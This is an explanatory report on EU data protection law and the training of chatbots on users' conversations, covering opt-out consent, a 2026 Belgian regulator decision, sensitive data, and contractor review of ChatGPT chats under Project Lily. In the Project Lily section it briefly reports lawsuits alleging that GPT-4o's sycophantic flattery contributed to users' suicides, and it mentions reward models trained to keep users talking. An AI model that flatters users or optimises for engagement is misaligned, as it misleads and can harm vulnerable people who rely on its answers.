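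Providers have a fair point that a thumbs-up is useless without the reply it refers to. That justifies keeping the reply and the request that prompted it. The rest of the conversation may sometimes help to explain a rating, but a company could ask the user before taking it.

Business accounts have a similar gap in consent. According to the commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic may train on chats from Claude for Work when someone sends feedback with the thumbs buttons. A nurse who rates a reply could therefore allow Anthropic to train on a conversation about a patient who hasn't consented.

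### Chats the company already holds

Withdrawing consent or objecting does not make earlier, lawful training unlawful, but it affects what a company may do next with the chats in its logs. Under Article 21, the company must "no longer process" the data for the purpose in question, and the article does not distinguish between old and new data.

OpenAI's promise seems to cover only new conversations. *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that after an opt-out, "new conversations will not be used to train our models", but it gives no such assurance about older ones. A user could delete the older conversations or send OpenAI a formal objection that names them, but most people would expect the opt-out to cover them too.

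Anthropic goes further, promising in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* to leave previously stored chats out of future training, though they remain in training that has already started and in finished models. A training run still in progress is awkward for the company because it is processing the data after the objection. Anthropic might argue that starting again would cost too much, but it would have to show that this cost outweighs Anna's interests. It is harder to say whether a finished model still contains her data.

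Objecting to training does not delete a user's stored chats. The company can keep them so that the user can reread them, because that is a different purpose with its own legal basis. If the company no longer has any valid purpose for keeping them, the user can demand erasure. When human reviewers have read a Gemini chat, Google disconnects it from the user's account and keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.

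### Teenagers

When a company offers an online service directly to a child and relies on consent to process the child's data, Article 8 GDPR requires a parent's authorisation if the child is under 16. Countries may lower this age to as low as 13. Article 8 does not apply to processing based on legitimate interest, so a company that trains by default on that basis does not need a parent's authorisation under this rule. It must still give a child's interests particular weight when it balances them against its own.

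Providers differ in how they handle minors' conversations. In March 2025 Google had Gemini's activity setting on by default for adults, while users under 18 could choose to turn it on. OpenAI lets a parent manage the training setting on a linked teenager's account, which protects only teenagers whose parents have linked the accounts and looked at the setting. Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training when King and colleagues checked. Anthropic does not allow minors to use Claude. It did not verify ages at sign-up in 2025, but since July 2026 it may ask users to confirm their age, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

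Google's and Microsoft's arrangements show that a company can treat teenagers differently and still train on adults' chats. Both arrangements depend on the company knowing the user's age.

### Would opt-in leave too little data?

Providers can argue that few users would opt in, and that those who did would not be typical. Microsoft told users that more diverse conversations help its models handle regional languages and cultural references.

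The largest companies have little reason to worry that opt-in would leave them with too little data. ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025, so if only 1% opted in, OpenAI would still have chats from 7 million people. Nie and colleagues described how Meta already discards most of its chats before training. Anthropic built Claude into a leading model while using ordinary chats only from people who opted in. More real conversations might have improved Claude, but Anthropic could evidently compete without them. The concern is stronger for a small company, or one trying to serve a language with few speakers.

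The worry about unrepresentative data is more serious. Volunteers may be more technical or less concerned about privacy, and they may have fewer medical questions. But opt-out data are skewed too, because the companies leave out business accounts and the most cautious users opt out. Ratings are even more skewed, because they come only from people who chose to rate. Engineers can correct for some of this with quotas, as Meta does, or by paying people from missing groups to take part.

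King and colleagues expect most users to leave the setting alone, citing research on the power of defaults. The settings pages give no figures for how many people switch training off, so the evidence here comes from another field. In a 2003 experiment, the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose with no default.

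Organ donation saves lives, so the experiment's 79% consent rate can't be expected to carry over to chatbot users donating their conversations. The experiment does show that a low opt-in rate can hide considerable willingness, which supports the providers' case for opt-out. But it also weakens that case by showing that many people accept whatever default they are given, so the extra chats a company gains by choosing opt-out come largely from people who have made no decision.

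Asking users to choose, with neither answer preselected, would show what they want and would probably bring in more data than a switch that is off by default and hidden in a menu. Anthropic came close to this in 2025, when it required every existing user to choose but set the switch to yes in advance.

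## Legitimate interest and sensitive data: the Belgian chatbot decision of 2026

Companies that train on chats by default mostly rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis. On 17 November 2026, Belgium's data protection authority published a decision that accepts this basis for ordinary conversations but requires explicit consent for sensitive ones. The case concerned an app that lets people create their own chatbots, according to the Autorité de protection des données' *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*. The complainants argued that the company behind the app had no valid legal basis for using people's data to train and run the chatbots.

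The authority distinguished "normal" conversation data from special category data. For the normal data, it found that the company had a legitimate interest in training its model and needed the data to make replies more coherent and exchanges more relevant. It also found that chatbot users can reasonably expect their data to be used this way, and that the company had several safeguards in place. Special category data includes anything that allows someone to infer a user's health, sexual orientation or religious beliefs. The company needed explicit consent to train on this data but had not obtained it.

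The company had also told users too little about how it used normal and special category data to run and train the chatbots. It corrected its privacy policy for normal data during the proceedings, so the authority ordered it to fix only the training on special category data and the information it gives users about that training.

Because the company had already made changes, the authority reprimanded it and gave it four months to comply. After that, the company must pay €1,000 a day for each of the two breaches that continues. A year of penalties at the full rate would total €730,000, which would hurt a small company but is a minor expense for a large one.

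The parties have 30 days to appeal, until 17 December if the period runs from publication. Appeals against the authority go to Belgium's Market Court, which often rules for the companies. act legal's *Belgian DPA annual report 2025* records that the court ruled on 25 appeals that year and annulled 13 decisions in whole or in part. Those cases covered every kind of data processing, so they are weak evidence of how this decision would fare.

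### The 2023 complaint against Chai Research

The authority did not name the app. On 15 April 2023, Dewitte and De Ketelaere (2023) had asked the authority to investigate a similar app, Chai, in *Complaint against Chai Research Corp*. Chai Research is the company that tested reward models on users' behaviour. Chai users could customise a chatbot by giving it a name, a "memory" of lasting details and a prompt that set the scene, and could share it with others.

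The complainants found no valid legal basis for what Chai did with the conversations. Its privacy policy cited legitimate business interests, contract, consent and legal obligations together, without specifying which covered which use. The policy did not mention the content of conversations, and it used "may" and similar verbs 68 times. The app had no way of checking users' ages, although a co-founder had in 2022 described the audience as "mostly teenagers". SAICC's *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, the complainants' own account, quotes another founder admitting on Reddit that the team had not thought about privacy.

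Several details of the Chai complaint match the 2026 case. Both concern an app for making personalised chatbots, and in both, more than one complainant alleged that the company lacked a legal basis. Chai had no office in the EU, according to Dewitte and De Ketelaere, so it had no lead authority and Belgium could decide the complaint alone. act legal also reports that the Belgian authority persuaded an unnamed American company with a conversational AI app to change its privacy practices and appoint a permanent EU representative.

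All this would fit Chai, but also other American companies. None of these documents connects the complaint to the decision, so it is unconfirmed that they are the same case. Whether they are would matter for the legal analysis, because Article 6 gives particular weight to children's interests and the authority's announcement does not mention children.

### The legitimate interest test

A company can rely on legitimate interest only if it meets three conditions: it pursues a legitimate interest, it needs the personal data for that interest, and people's interests and rights do not outweigh it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest explain these conditions in detail. The board adopted the final version on 10 November, a week before the Belgian announcement. Companies should not treat legitimate interest as a last resort, or choose it because it looks less demanding than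 consent. They have to assess all three conditions and document the assessment before they start processing the data.

The interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and "present and effective", so a company cannot rely on a benefit that might arise later. It can be commercial, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in October 2024 in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, from December 2024, lists developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example of an interest that may be legitimate.

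Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, stresses the difference between an interest and a purpose. The interest is the benefit the company wants, and the purpose is what it processes the data for. In the Belgian case, the benefit was a chatbot with more coherent and relevant replies, and the purpose was training the model. Chai Research's reward models, by contrast, predicted whether users would keep talking. A company that trains for longer conversations pursues a different benefit, which the Belgian finding does not cover.

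To assess necessity, the EDPB asks whether the company could reasonably achieve its interest "just as effectively" by means that restrict people's rights less. Under Opinion 28/2024, the company should also consider how much personal data it uses and whether it could do without that data.

The Belgian authority accepted that the training was necessary. Meta's better results with recent prompts support that view, while Anthropic's success with chats from people who had opted in counts against it. An alternative rules out using real chats only if it works "just as effectively", which favours the company because an alternative that produces a somewhat worse chatbot does not meet that standard. But a company that needs some chats does not necessarily need all of them, or need to keep them for five years. A provider could often train on a sample and delete the rest.

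The last condition requires the company to weigh its interest against the effects on people. It has to consider how revealing the data are, what could happen to the people concerned, whether they would expect the use, and what the company has done to protect them. France's regulator, the CNIL, published guidance on this in June 2025. The measures it recommends include letting people object in advance without giving a reason, removing identifying details soon after collection, and making the model less likely to reproduce its training data.

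European guidance has changed on which safeguards count in the balancing test for legitimate interest. In Opinion 28/2024 the EDPB warned companies not to confuse mitigating measures with steps the GDPR already requires. Wery reports that under the final 2026 guidelines, the test also considers safeguards required by the GDPR and the benefits of the processing. A provider could then count the security of its logs in its favour, even though the GDPR already requires it. This makes the test easier to pass. It also affects how widely the Belgian finding applies, because the authority relied on "several safeguards" without listing them in its announcement.

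Wery considers it unresolved how far a regulator may replace a company's reasonable assessment with its own. A company that has not documented its assessment is in a poor position to raise that question. According to act legal, inadequately documented assessments of legitimate interest were among the problems that Belgian inspectors repeatedly found in AI projects.

Suppose Anna asks her chatbot only for a leek soup recipe. The company wants to improve its answers, it has a direct relationship with her, and training on her request can do little harm. If the company tells her clearly about the training and lets her switch it off, the balance probably favours the company. Her question about joint pain and her sister's lupus needs separate analysis because it contains health data.

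### Whether users expect their chats to train a model

Under Recital 47 of the GDPR, legitimate interest depends partly on what people can reasonably expect at the time and in the context in which a company collects their data. The Belgian authority found that chatbot users can expect their ordinary conversations to be used for training, but also that this company had told them too little about it. The two findings are compatible only if people know from other sources that chatbots are trained on conversations. That is plausible in 2026, after years of news coverage, but less so for anyone who used the app several years earlier.

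Telling people about the training would not be enough either, because according to Opinion 28/2024, a company cannot assume that people expect a use of their data merely because its privacy policy mentions it. The opinion also suggests considering whether a model uses someone's data to adapt its answers to that person or to change the service for all customers. Anna surely expects the chatbot to take her aching joints into account two messages later, but she may not expect her message to influence its answers to a stranger next year.

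In a survey of 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, 82% rated their chats as sensitive. This is another reason for caution, but it does not refute the Belgian finding. People can consider a conversation sensitive and still expect the company to use it, perhaps with resignation. The legal test also concerns what is reasonable to expect, which a poll cannot decide. Finally, Americans using ChatGPT may differ from Belgians using an app for custom chatbots.

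The survey does cast doubt on how much the finding covers. The users' idea of "sensitive" was probably broader than Article 9, which does not protect details of a salary or a quarrel with a landlord. Conversations about such matters belong to the authority's "normal" group, but they can still embarrass or harm people if someone else reads them. A company should give that risk weight in the balancing test even where it does not need explicit consent, or it will underestimate the effects on its users.

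The Court of Justice was sceptical of a similar argument in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Meta had combined people's Facebook data with data about their visits to other websites and apps. The court accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this interest could outweigh those of users, because the processing was extensive, affected them significantly and was not something they could reasonably expect. A chatbot provider is in a stronger position because people type their messages into its own service, but those messages can be far more intimate than records of website and app visits.

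A provider might also win the balancing test without showing that users expected the training. PPC Land's *Belgian court overturns data fine in direct marketing ruling* describes a case in which the Belgian authority had lost on this point. The court held that a lack of reasonable expectations does not by itself decide the test against a company, especially if the processing is limited, involves no sensitive information and may benefit people. That reasoning helps a provider justify training on the soup recipe, but it helps less with millions of chats, some of which concern users' health.

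Expectations are hardest to establish for people who never used the chatbot. Computable's *Bijna kwart Nederlanders plakt andermans appje in AI* (2026), a press release, reports that nearly a quarter of Dutch people paste other people's messages into AI tools, and that 29% enter their own sensitive data. Anna asked a chatbot about her sister Marie's diagnosis, and Marie may not know that she did. The argument that chatbot users know how chatbots work cannot apply to Marie, so the company has to justify using her data in some other way.

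### Why ordinary and sensitive chats are hard to separate

Legitimate interest is not among the exceptions in Article 9, so a company cannot rely on it alone to train on Anna's medical question, however useful the question might be. A few exceptions could in theory help a chatbot company, such as those for data people have manifestly made public or for scientific research permitted by law, but they do not fit a private conversation with a commercial chatbot very well. The Belgian authority concluded that this leaves explicit consent.

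A company therefore has to know which chats contain such data. Some are easy to recognise, such as Anna's, in which she names her symptoms and her sister's disease. But the Court of Justice has interpreted Article 9 so broadly that many apparently harmless chats may fall under it too.

In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the court considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of some publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. The ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A reader who sees that a man's partner is called Jonas can infer the man's sexual orientation, even though a name is not sensitive in itself. The court held that data which reveal such information indirectly also fall under Article 9.

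Chats contain many similar clues. A user who asks how to word an anniversary card to "my husband Tom" reveals something about his sexual orientation if his account shows that he is a man. Someone who asks for a filling meal to eat before dawn during Ramadan probably reveals their religion. A filter that searches for the names of diseases or churches would not flag either message.

The inference does not have to be certain or even correct. In the Meta case, the court held that it does not matter whether the information revealed is accurate or whether the company wanted to obtain it. The court went further in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), holding that customers' online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data even though a customer might have been buying the medicine for somebody else. Anna's question would probably count as health data even if a new keyboard had caused her aches.

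The Meta judgment (C-252/21) also covers companies that collect sensitive and ordinary data as a block and cannot separate them at the time of collection. If the block contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies, Article 9 prohibits processing the whole block. Read strictly, this could rule out training on a log of ten million chats because one of them mentions lupus. The EDPB repeated the rule in Opinion 28/2024 but excluded the use of special category data from its analysis.

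The Belgian division into two groups is compatible with this judgment if a company sorts the chats before training and uses only the ordinary ones. If it cannot sort them reliably, the authority's permission to train on "normal" data is much less useful than it seems. Much depends on how accurate the sorting must be, and the announcement gives no standard for that.

A very broad reading of the rulings would require companies to get explicit consent for nearly all chats, because almost any long conversation allows some guess about a person's health, beliefs or relationships. Legitimate interest would then have almost no role left, which would be an odd result. The authority evidently did not read the rulings that way, since it found that the app could lawfully train on normal conversations. A workable test might consider how strongly the chat supports the inference and whether an ordinary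 reader would draw it. The court has not set such a test for chatbots, so a company that applies its own takes a legal risk.

### Filtering Anna's chat or asking for her consent

One way to comply is to find the sensitive chats and leave them out. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, recommend several measures for data that companies copy from websites: excluding certain categories from collection, filtering by syntax afterwards, replacing real data with synthetic data, and anonymising or pseudonymising the real data. Chat providers could use the same techniques after a conversation.

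Syntax filters match patterns, so they work well on telephone numbers and email addresses. They would not flag "my finger joints have ached for six weeks" as health data. To detect that, a company needs a model that classifies messages by meaning, and such a model makes mistakes.

Suppose a general chatbot has 10 million chats, and 5% of them contain special category data. Its filter catches 95% of the sensitive chats and wrongly removes 5% of the others. On these invented figures, the filter removes 950,000 chats, half of which were not sensitive, and misses 25,000 sensitive ones, which make up about 0.3% of the remaining training set. Now suppose a companion app with the same number of chats uses the same filter, but half of its chats concern sex, health or religion. The filter misses 250,000 sensitive chats, or 5% of what remains.

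The 0.3% figure looks like an acceptable residue, whereas 5% suggests that the company is training on its users' sex lives. Both figures are too high if the law forbids any use of sensitive data without consent. The CNIL is more lenient about web scraping. Under its guidance, incidentally collecting a small amount of sensitive data, despite serious efforts to exclude it, does not automatically make the processing unlawful, provided that the company deletes the data once it becomes aware of it. Collection is harder to call incidental when an app invites people to confide in an artificial friend.

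To filter out Anna's message, the company must first analyse it to find out that it concerns her health, and that analysis is itself processing of health data. On a strict view, the filtering therefore needs an Article 9 exception too. The text of the GDPR does not clearly solve this problem, although it would be perverse if the law prevented a company from looking for the data it must exclude.

The company must then decide how much of Anna's chat to remove. Deleting the word "lupus" and Marie's name would not be enough, because Reply A still lists blood tests for an autoimmune disease. Deleting the whole exchange would be safer, but the company would lose Anna's choice between the two replies, which its engineers wanted most. It could instead write a synthetic version in which an invented patient has similar symptoms. If the details are different enough that nobody can trace them to Anna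 or Marie, the company keeps a useful medical example without their story. It would need to be careful about reusing Anna's choice, though, because she made it about her own symptoms and the other reply might be better for the invented patient.

The other way to comply is to get Anna's explicit consent, which requires an express statement. A training switch that is already on would not qualify, and neither would her decision to type a medical question. The company would have to explain that it wants to train its models on conversations that may reveal her health, religion or sex life, and she would have to agree to that specifically. A separate box that she ticks herself, next to a clear explanation, could be enough if she can refuse and still use the chatbot.

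The app could ask for consent at sign-up or when a sensitive subject arises. A request at sign-up is easy to build, but Anna might agree without imagining that she would ever discuss lupus with a chatbot. A request during the chat would be more informative, because the app could tell her that her message seems to concern her health and ask whether it may use this conversation for training. But it would also interrupt a worried person at a bad moment, and the app could ask only if its classifier recognised the subject.

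Consent would reduce the need for filtering, but Anna's consent would not cover Marie. The company would still have to remove the diagnosis and anything else about Marie, or get her consent, which is hardly practical when it has no relationship with her.

Many providers may find it simplest to ask users for explicit consent to training on all their chats and to exclude the chats of everyone who does not give it. They would then need to screen the remaining chats only for sensitive data about other people. But they would give up much of what the Belgian authority had just allowed, because they would no longer train on ordinary chats from people who never answered. A provider with an accurate filter has more to gain from relying on legitimate interest than one whose users talk mostly about their private lives.

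### What the Digital Omnibus would change

On 19 November 2025, almost exactly a year before the Belgian announcement, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR on the points that decided this case.

| Question | GDPR in December 2026 | Commission's proposal | Effect on a similar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can legitimate interest cover AI training? | Yes, if the company passes the three-part test | The law would say so expressly, and people could object without giving a reason | Training on ordinary chats would rest on firmer ground |
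| Can a company train on special category data without consent? | Only under another Article 9 exception | A new exception for AI, if the company tries to avoid such data and removes what it finds | The company might not breach Article 9 over a few chats that a good filter missed |
| When are data personal? | When someone can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, though the answer can differ between organisations | Data would be personal for an organisation only if that organisation could reasonably identify the person | A partner that receives chats without account details might fall outside the GDPR |

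The proposal on legitimate interest would change less than its critics suggest. The Commission's text keeps the necessity requirement and makes an exception where people's interests outweigh the company's. *RGPD et IA* (Fernandez, 2026), a web agency's guide for businesses, also describes a strict test that would remain in place. The privacy organisation noyb, a critic quoted in Security.NL's *EU-lidstaten voor het trainen van AI op gegevens van EU-burgers* (2026), argues that the law would automatically put AI companies' interests above people's rights. It also warns that companies could use decades-old chats and data about people who were never their customers.

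Noyb's concern still has some merit. A law that names AI development as a possible legitimate interest would make that interest harder for a regulator to reject at the outset, and companies would cite the law in disputes. In return, the proposal would let users such as Anna object to AI training without giving the explanation of their particular situation that Article 21 now requires.

The new exception for sensitive data would change the Belgian result more, though perhaps not for this app. The company would have to take effective measures to avoid collecting or using special category data, and to remove any it later found in its training data or model. If removal required disproportionate effort, the company would instead have to stop the data from influencing the model's output or reaching other people. The CNIL already takes a similar position on leftover sensitive data from websites.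 The exception would also help with the filter problem, because a company could rely on it while searching for the data it had to remove.

Under a recital in the proposal, companies that need sensitive data for their purpose cannot use the exception. A general chatbot that filters out medical questions but misses Anna's could probably use it. A companion app that trains on erotic conversations to write better ones would still need explicit consent. Before relying on the exception, the Belgian app would have to show that it had seriously tried to keep sensitive chats out of training.

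The change to the definition of personal data could matter more than either of these provisions. Suppose Anna's provider removes her account details and sends the chat to another company that trains reward models. If that company has no reasonable means of identifying Anna or Marie, the chat would not be personal data for that company. The company would need neither a legal basis nor explicit consent, and neither sister could object to its training. The provider could still link the chat to Anna, so its duties would remain.

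The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' use of data, criticised the plans in a joint opinion in February 2026. They urged legislators to drop the new definition because they thought it went well beyond the Court of Justice's case law and would considerably narrow the protection of personal data. They saw no need for a special rule on legitimate interest, since companies can already use that basis for AI under Opinion 28/2024. They were more sympathetic to an exception for leftover sensitive data, but wanted clearer limits on it.

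The member states' position of October 2026 partly follows that advice. It keeps the current definition of personal data but still treats AI training as a legitimate interest. The proposal was not yet law in December 2026, and Parliament's position was not due until February 2027. Even a quick agreement would probably come after the Belgian company's four-month deadline, so under the current GDPR the company has to obtain explicit consent or keep sensitive chats out of its training.

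## People reading and rating real chats: OpenAI's Project Lily

If an automatic filter misses health information in a chat, a human reviewer may see it. On 14 September 2026 the news site 404 Media revealed that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, under the internal name Project Lily. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) drew on leaked documents and real user prompts.

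The contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies, and they can see whole conversations. According to the documents, the contractors are training the model to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. Several lawsuits allege that GPT-4o's flattery contributed to users' suicides. Users' thumbs-up ratings tend to reward flattery, but a paid reviewer with instructions can mark down a reply that the user liked.

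Reviewers do not see usernames. But they can see a summary of the user's stored memories above the prompt, according to Constantin's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where in the world they may live.

OpenAI replied that it tries to remove personal information before prompts reach the reviewers, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. 404 Media also asked where the company tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer until after the article came out, when it pointed to a help page. An OpenAI help page did disclose the practice in August 2026, before the article. It says authorised staff and "trusted service providers" may access content to improve models unless the user has opted out. It also mentions sending "select portions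 of content" to outside firms for annotation, wording that does not suggest whole conversations are sent.

Anthropic told 404 Media that it, like OpenAI, uses human review. Constantin reports that Anthropic limits this to users who turn on the relevant setting, and that it removes account identifiers first. In Anthropic's 2025 pop-up, however, the setting was already on. Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats.

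The risk to any one user is small. Suppose 500 contractors each read 100 chats a day, five days a week. They would read 250,000 chats a week, or one for every 3,600 of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users. But if 5% of those chats contained special category data, the contractors would still read 12,500 sensitive chats a week.

### What the Privacy Filter removes and misses

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small language model that labels the personal information in a text so that other software can replace it with placeholders. It labels eight kinds: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates that identify someone, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI released the model for anyone to use in April 2026 and uses a fine-tuned version itself.

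None of the eight labels covers health, so the filter would not remove Anna's symptoms or her sister's diagnosis. This is partly deliberate. OpenAI (2026) explains in the filter's model card that the filter often preserves context that is not strongly linked to a person.

The filter also misses some of the personal text it is meant to find. It found 98.0% on a large synthetic benchmark and 79.5% on a synthetic set of medical consultations and legal questions, which is closer to Anna's chat. Fine-tuning on a tenth of that set's training examples raised the second figure to 96.0%, so OpenAI's internal version may do better than the public one. But the medical and legal set counts only details about the person asking, so the 96.0% does not show how well the filter protects people like Marie.

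Much depends on how a user phrases things. OpenAI tested short English sentences with a clue just before a detail, such as "This is my home landline number", and the same kinds of detail without any clue.

| Type of detail | Found with a clue before it | Found without a clue |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 99.4% | 88.5% |
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 31.8% |
| Identifying dates | 89.4% | 22.0% |
| Addresses | 41.4% | 21.4% |

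Most details in a real chat have some context around them, so the last column is close to a worst case. The filter does poorly on addresses with or without context. It can also miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials.

These error rates apply to single details, and a long chat may contain many. On the large benchmark, the filter found 93.7% of the details in Dutch texts. If Anna wrote in Dutch and included five such details, there would be a 28% chance that the filter missed at least one, assuming its errors were independent. OpenAI warns that the filter is not "an anonymization, compliance, or safety guarantee" and advises extra caution with medical and legal text.

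### What Meta's contractors saw

Contractors for Meta had described a similar problem a year earlier. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) summarises Business Insider's interviews with four of them, who reviewed conversations with Meta's AI through Alignerr and Outlier, two platforms that recruit such workers. They said users gave their real names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some users talked to the chatbot as they would to a friend or a romantic partner, and sent selfies and explicit photos.

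The contractors also said that unredacted personal data was more common in their Meta projects than in similar work for other Silicon Valley companies. Four people's impressions cannot establish how common it was across Meta's chats, but their comparison suggests that other companies had removed more of it.

Meta answered that it limits the personal information contractors see and instructs them how to handle any they come across. It said it lets them see certain personal information on projects to personalise its AI, in line with its published privacy policies and terms. That is a reasonable explanation for some of the work. Contractors need to know something about a user to judge whether a reply suits that user, so a better filter would not solve the whole problem.

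Companies have used people in this way for years. Smith recalls reports from 2019 that Apple's contractors heard sensitive recordings from Siri and that thousands of Amazon workers transcribed clips from Alexa. One person who works with the ChatGPT prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations, though a company could argue that, after such reports, users should expect human review.

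### EDPS v SRB: when stripped data are still personal

If a reviewer cannot tell who wrote a chat, a company might argue that it has not shared personal data. The main ruling on that argument is the CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025).

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After it intervened at the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, it had to decide whether the bank's former shareholders and creditors were owed compensation, and it invited them to comment. They first proved their identity and later submitted comments through an online form, which gave each comment a random 33-digit code. In June 2019 the SRB sent 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte for analysis. Deloitte received the codes, but only the SRB could use them to identify who wrote each comment.

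The SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte, and some commenters complained. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reprimanded the SRB. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023 because the EDPS should have checked whether Deloitte could identify the commenters. On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice overturned the General Court's judgment.

The court held that the comments were about the people who wrote them, because personal opinions are "necessarily closely linked" to the person who holds them, in the words of the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The same reasoning covers Anna's preference for Reply A.

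The court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, rejecting the supervisor's view. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which held the key. They might not be for Deloitte if it could neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify the commenters in other ways, such as by cross-checking with other information. A theoretical possibility of identifying someone does not make the data personal if doing so is illegal or would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work. But if the recipient passes the data to someone who has reasonable means of identifying people, the data are personal for that transfer and for what the new recipient does with them.

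The SRB still lost on the duty to inform. When a controller collects personal data, it must tell people who the recipients will be, so that they can decide whether to provide the data. At that point, there is no recipient yet whose ability to identify them could be examined. The CJEU therefore assessed the duty from the SRB's perspective, and it made no difference whether Deloitte could later identify anyone.

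The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) points out that the GDPR has the same definition of personal data and transparency duties. The case went back to the General Court to settle a remaining point, and both parties then withdrew it, according to Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*. The Court of Justice's interpretation still guides regulators.

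### A contractor who cannot identify Anna

Suppose a contractor reads Anna's chat after the filter has removed Marie's name. The contractor learns that a woman has aching joints and a sister with lupus, but has no realistic way to identify her. OpenAI can still link the chat to Anna's account, so for OpenAI it remains personal data. OpenAI also had to tell Anna about the reviewers when she typed her message, whether or not the contractor can identify her.

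Suppose the memory summary also shows that she lives in Ghent and teaches the harp. Ghent cannot have many harp teachers, so a contractor might find her in a few minutes with a search engine. The chat would then probably be personal data for the contractor too, even though the filter had worked as designed.

Even the version without the harp is probably personal data for a labelling firm. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July, distinguishes recipients that decide for themselves what to do with data from those that work on a controller's behalf. If a hospital sends patient records without identifying details to an independent research institute, whether they are personal data for the institute depends on whether it can identify the patients. But if a shop sends customer records to an agency for analysis on its behalf, the agency must treat them as personal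 data if the shop can identify the customers. A labelling firm that rates chats under OpenAI's instructions resembles the agency.

The draft may not settle the question. Deloitte was also working under contract, and the court suggested that the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. The supervisor had argued from the contract, but the CJEU decided the case without examining that argument. A labelling firm could cite the ruling in its own defence. The EDPB has the stronger argument, because otherwise a company could send its most sensitive work to outsiders who would then have no duties under the GDPR.

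### Duties towards users, labelling firms and reviewers

The GDPR requires a company to name the recipients of personal data, or at least the categories of recipients, and a processor counts as a recipient. "Service providers that annotate chats" would be a category, so OpenAI is in a better position than the SRB, which left Deloitte out altogether. But the information must also be easy to find and understand when the company collects the data, and a help page that users have to look for meets that requirement poorly. A line beside the text box, such as "People may read this chat to improve ChatGPT", would be much clearer.

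Anna can also ask for more detail later. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that people using their right of access can generally demand the actual names of the recipients. The company must also inform Marie, but it need not track her down if that would take disproportionate effort. In that case, it must protect her interests in other ways, such as by publishing the information.

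The company needs a written contract with each labelling firm that acts as its processor. Under Article 28, the firm may use the chats only on the company's documented instructions, must bind its workers to confidentiality, and may bring in another firm only with the company's permission. It must allow inspections and delete or return the data when the work ends. When the reviewers work outside Europe, the rules on transfers abroad also apply.

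Data minimisation limits what each reviewer should see. A reviewer judging a soup recipe needs the request and the reply, but not the user's medical history or home town. Reviewers checking for sycophancy sometimes need the whole conversation, because a chatbot may give in only after twenty messages of pressure. Reviewers rarely need the memory summary unless they are checking whether ChatGPT used a memory properly. Even then, a less specific detail would often be enough, such as "lives in Europe" instead of "lives in Ghent".

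OpenAI says it uses technical access controls and limits access to people who need it. These measures evidently did not stop someone from showing real users' prompts to a reporter. The public had good reason to know what was leaked, but the leak also showed that a reviewer can take a chat out of the company's control. If the chat contains personal data, the labelling firm must tell the company without undue delay, and the company must notify the regulator within 72 hours unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

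Project Lily very probably also needs a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks that a controller must complete before it starts processing the data. Article 35 specifically requires one for large-scale use of special category data. A useful assessment would measure, for each language, how often a chat gets through the filter with any identifying detail left in it. If the remaining risk is high, the company must consult its regulator before going ahead.

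A reviewer's written criticisms are opinions, so by the reasoning in EDPS v SRB they are personal data about the reviewer, as long as someone can link them to that person. Where the GDPR covers the labelling firm or its client, reviewers also have a right to know how the companies use their ratings and monitor their work.

### Whether people need to read real chats

OpenAI has a good argument for having people read real chats. Some expert testers sensed a problem with its sycophantic April 2025 update that the company's other tests had missed. Real chats also contain problems that nobody at the company would have thought to test for. A company that stopped all human review might protect Anna's privacy but leave her with a chatbot that tells her the joint pain is only stress.

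This does not establish that contractors must read chats from people who don't know the contractors exist. Synthetic prompts work well for problems the company already knows about. A tester can pose as a user who is plainly wrong about a medicine, insist on the claim for ten messages and see whether the chatbot starts to agree. This may be a better measure of sycophancy than a real chat because the tester knows the right answer. But invented users may not resemble real ones.

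OpenAI's own filter scored much lower when the text changed from general examples to medical and legal questions, which supports the claim that a model needs data similar to what it will process in use. But those questions were synthetic, and fine-tuning on them solved most of the problem. OpenAI found that using even 1% of the training examples raised the filter's F1 score, which combines how much it finds with how much it wrongly marks, from 54.5% to 87.9%. A chatbot might need many more examples, because conversation is a much broader task than masking names, but the result still suggests starting with a small, well-chosen sample.

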